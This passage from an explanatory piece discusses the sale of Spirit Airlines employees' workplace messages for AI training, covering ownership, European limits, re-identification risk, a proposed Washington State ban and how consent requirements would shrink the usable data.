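Contractors in a supervised session know what they are selling, but Spirit's staff wrote their messages to run an airline, and many had left before anyone proposed selling the messages. Employers in the United States generally own what employees write as part of their jobs. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, point out that the original sale agreement mentioned only consumers' privacy. The rules are stricter in Europe, where a defunct company can't sell data it never had the right to sell, as Constantin (2026) notes in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*.

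Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. About 17,000 people lost their jobs when Spirit closed. Suppose a reader can tell from a message that its writer worked at a base with a tenth of the staff, held a job that one in 20 employees had, and joined in a year when one in 20 did. If those three facts are unrelated, only about four people fit, and a former colleague could probably guess which of them wrote it.

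Making the data safer can also make it less useful. The process for Spirit's records aims to preserve the links between them, because an agent learns more from a connected ticket, chat and repair than from each one separately. Those links also make it easier to work out who sent a message. Google has promised not to try to identify senders, but that promise offers less protection if someone steals a copy of the data.

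Lawmakers in Washington State want to go further than the Spirit agreement. Their proposed Worker Data Privacy Act would ban the sale of workers' data even with names removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, said that state law now lets employers treat staff messages "essentially like scrap metal". The ban would cover e-mails from 2015 as well as those from 2026, so developers could not buy some of the most reliably dated human writing.

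Requiring sellers to ask permission would be a milder rule, but it could still shrink the supply considerably. If 80% of staff agree to a sale and each person decides independently, all five people in a conversation would consent about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). The seller could delete the messages of those who refuse, but that would leave gaps in the long, varied conversations that buyers value most.
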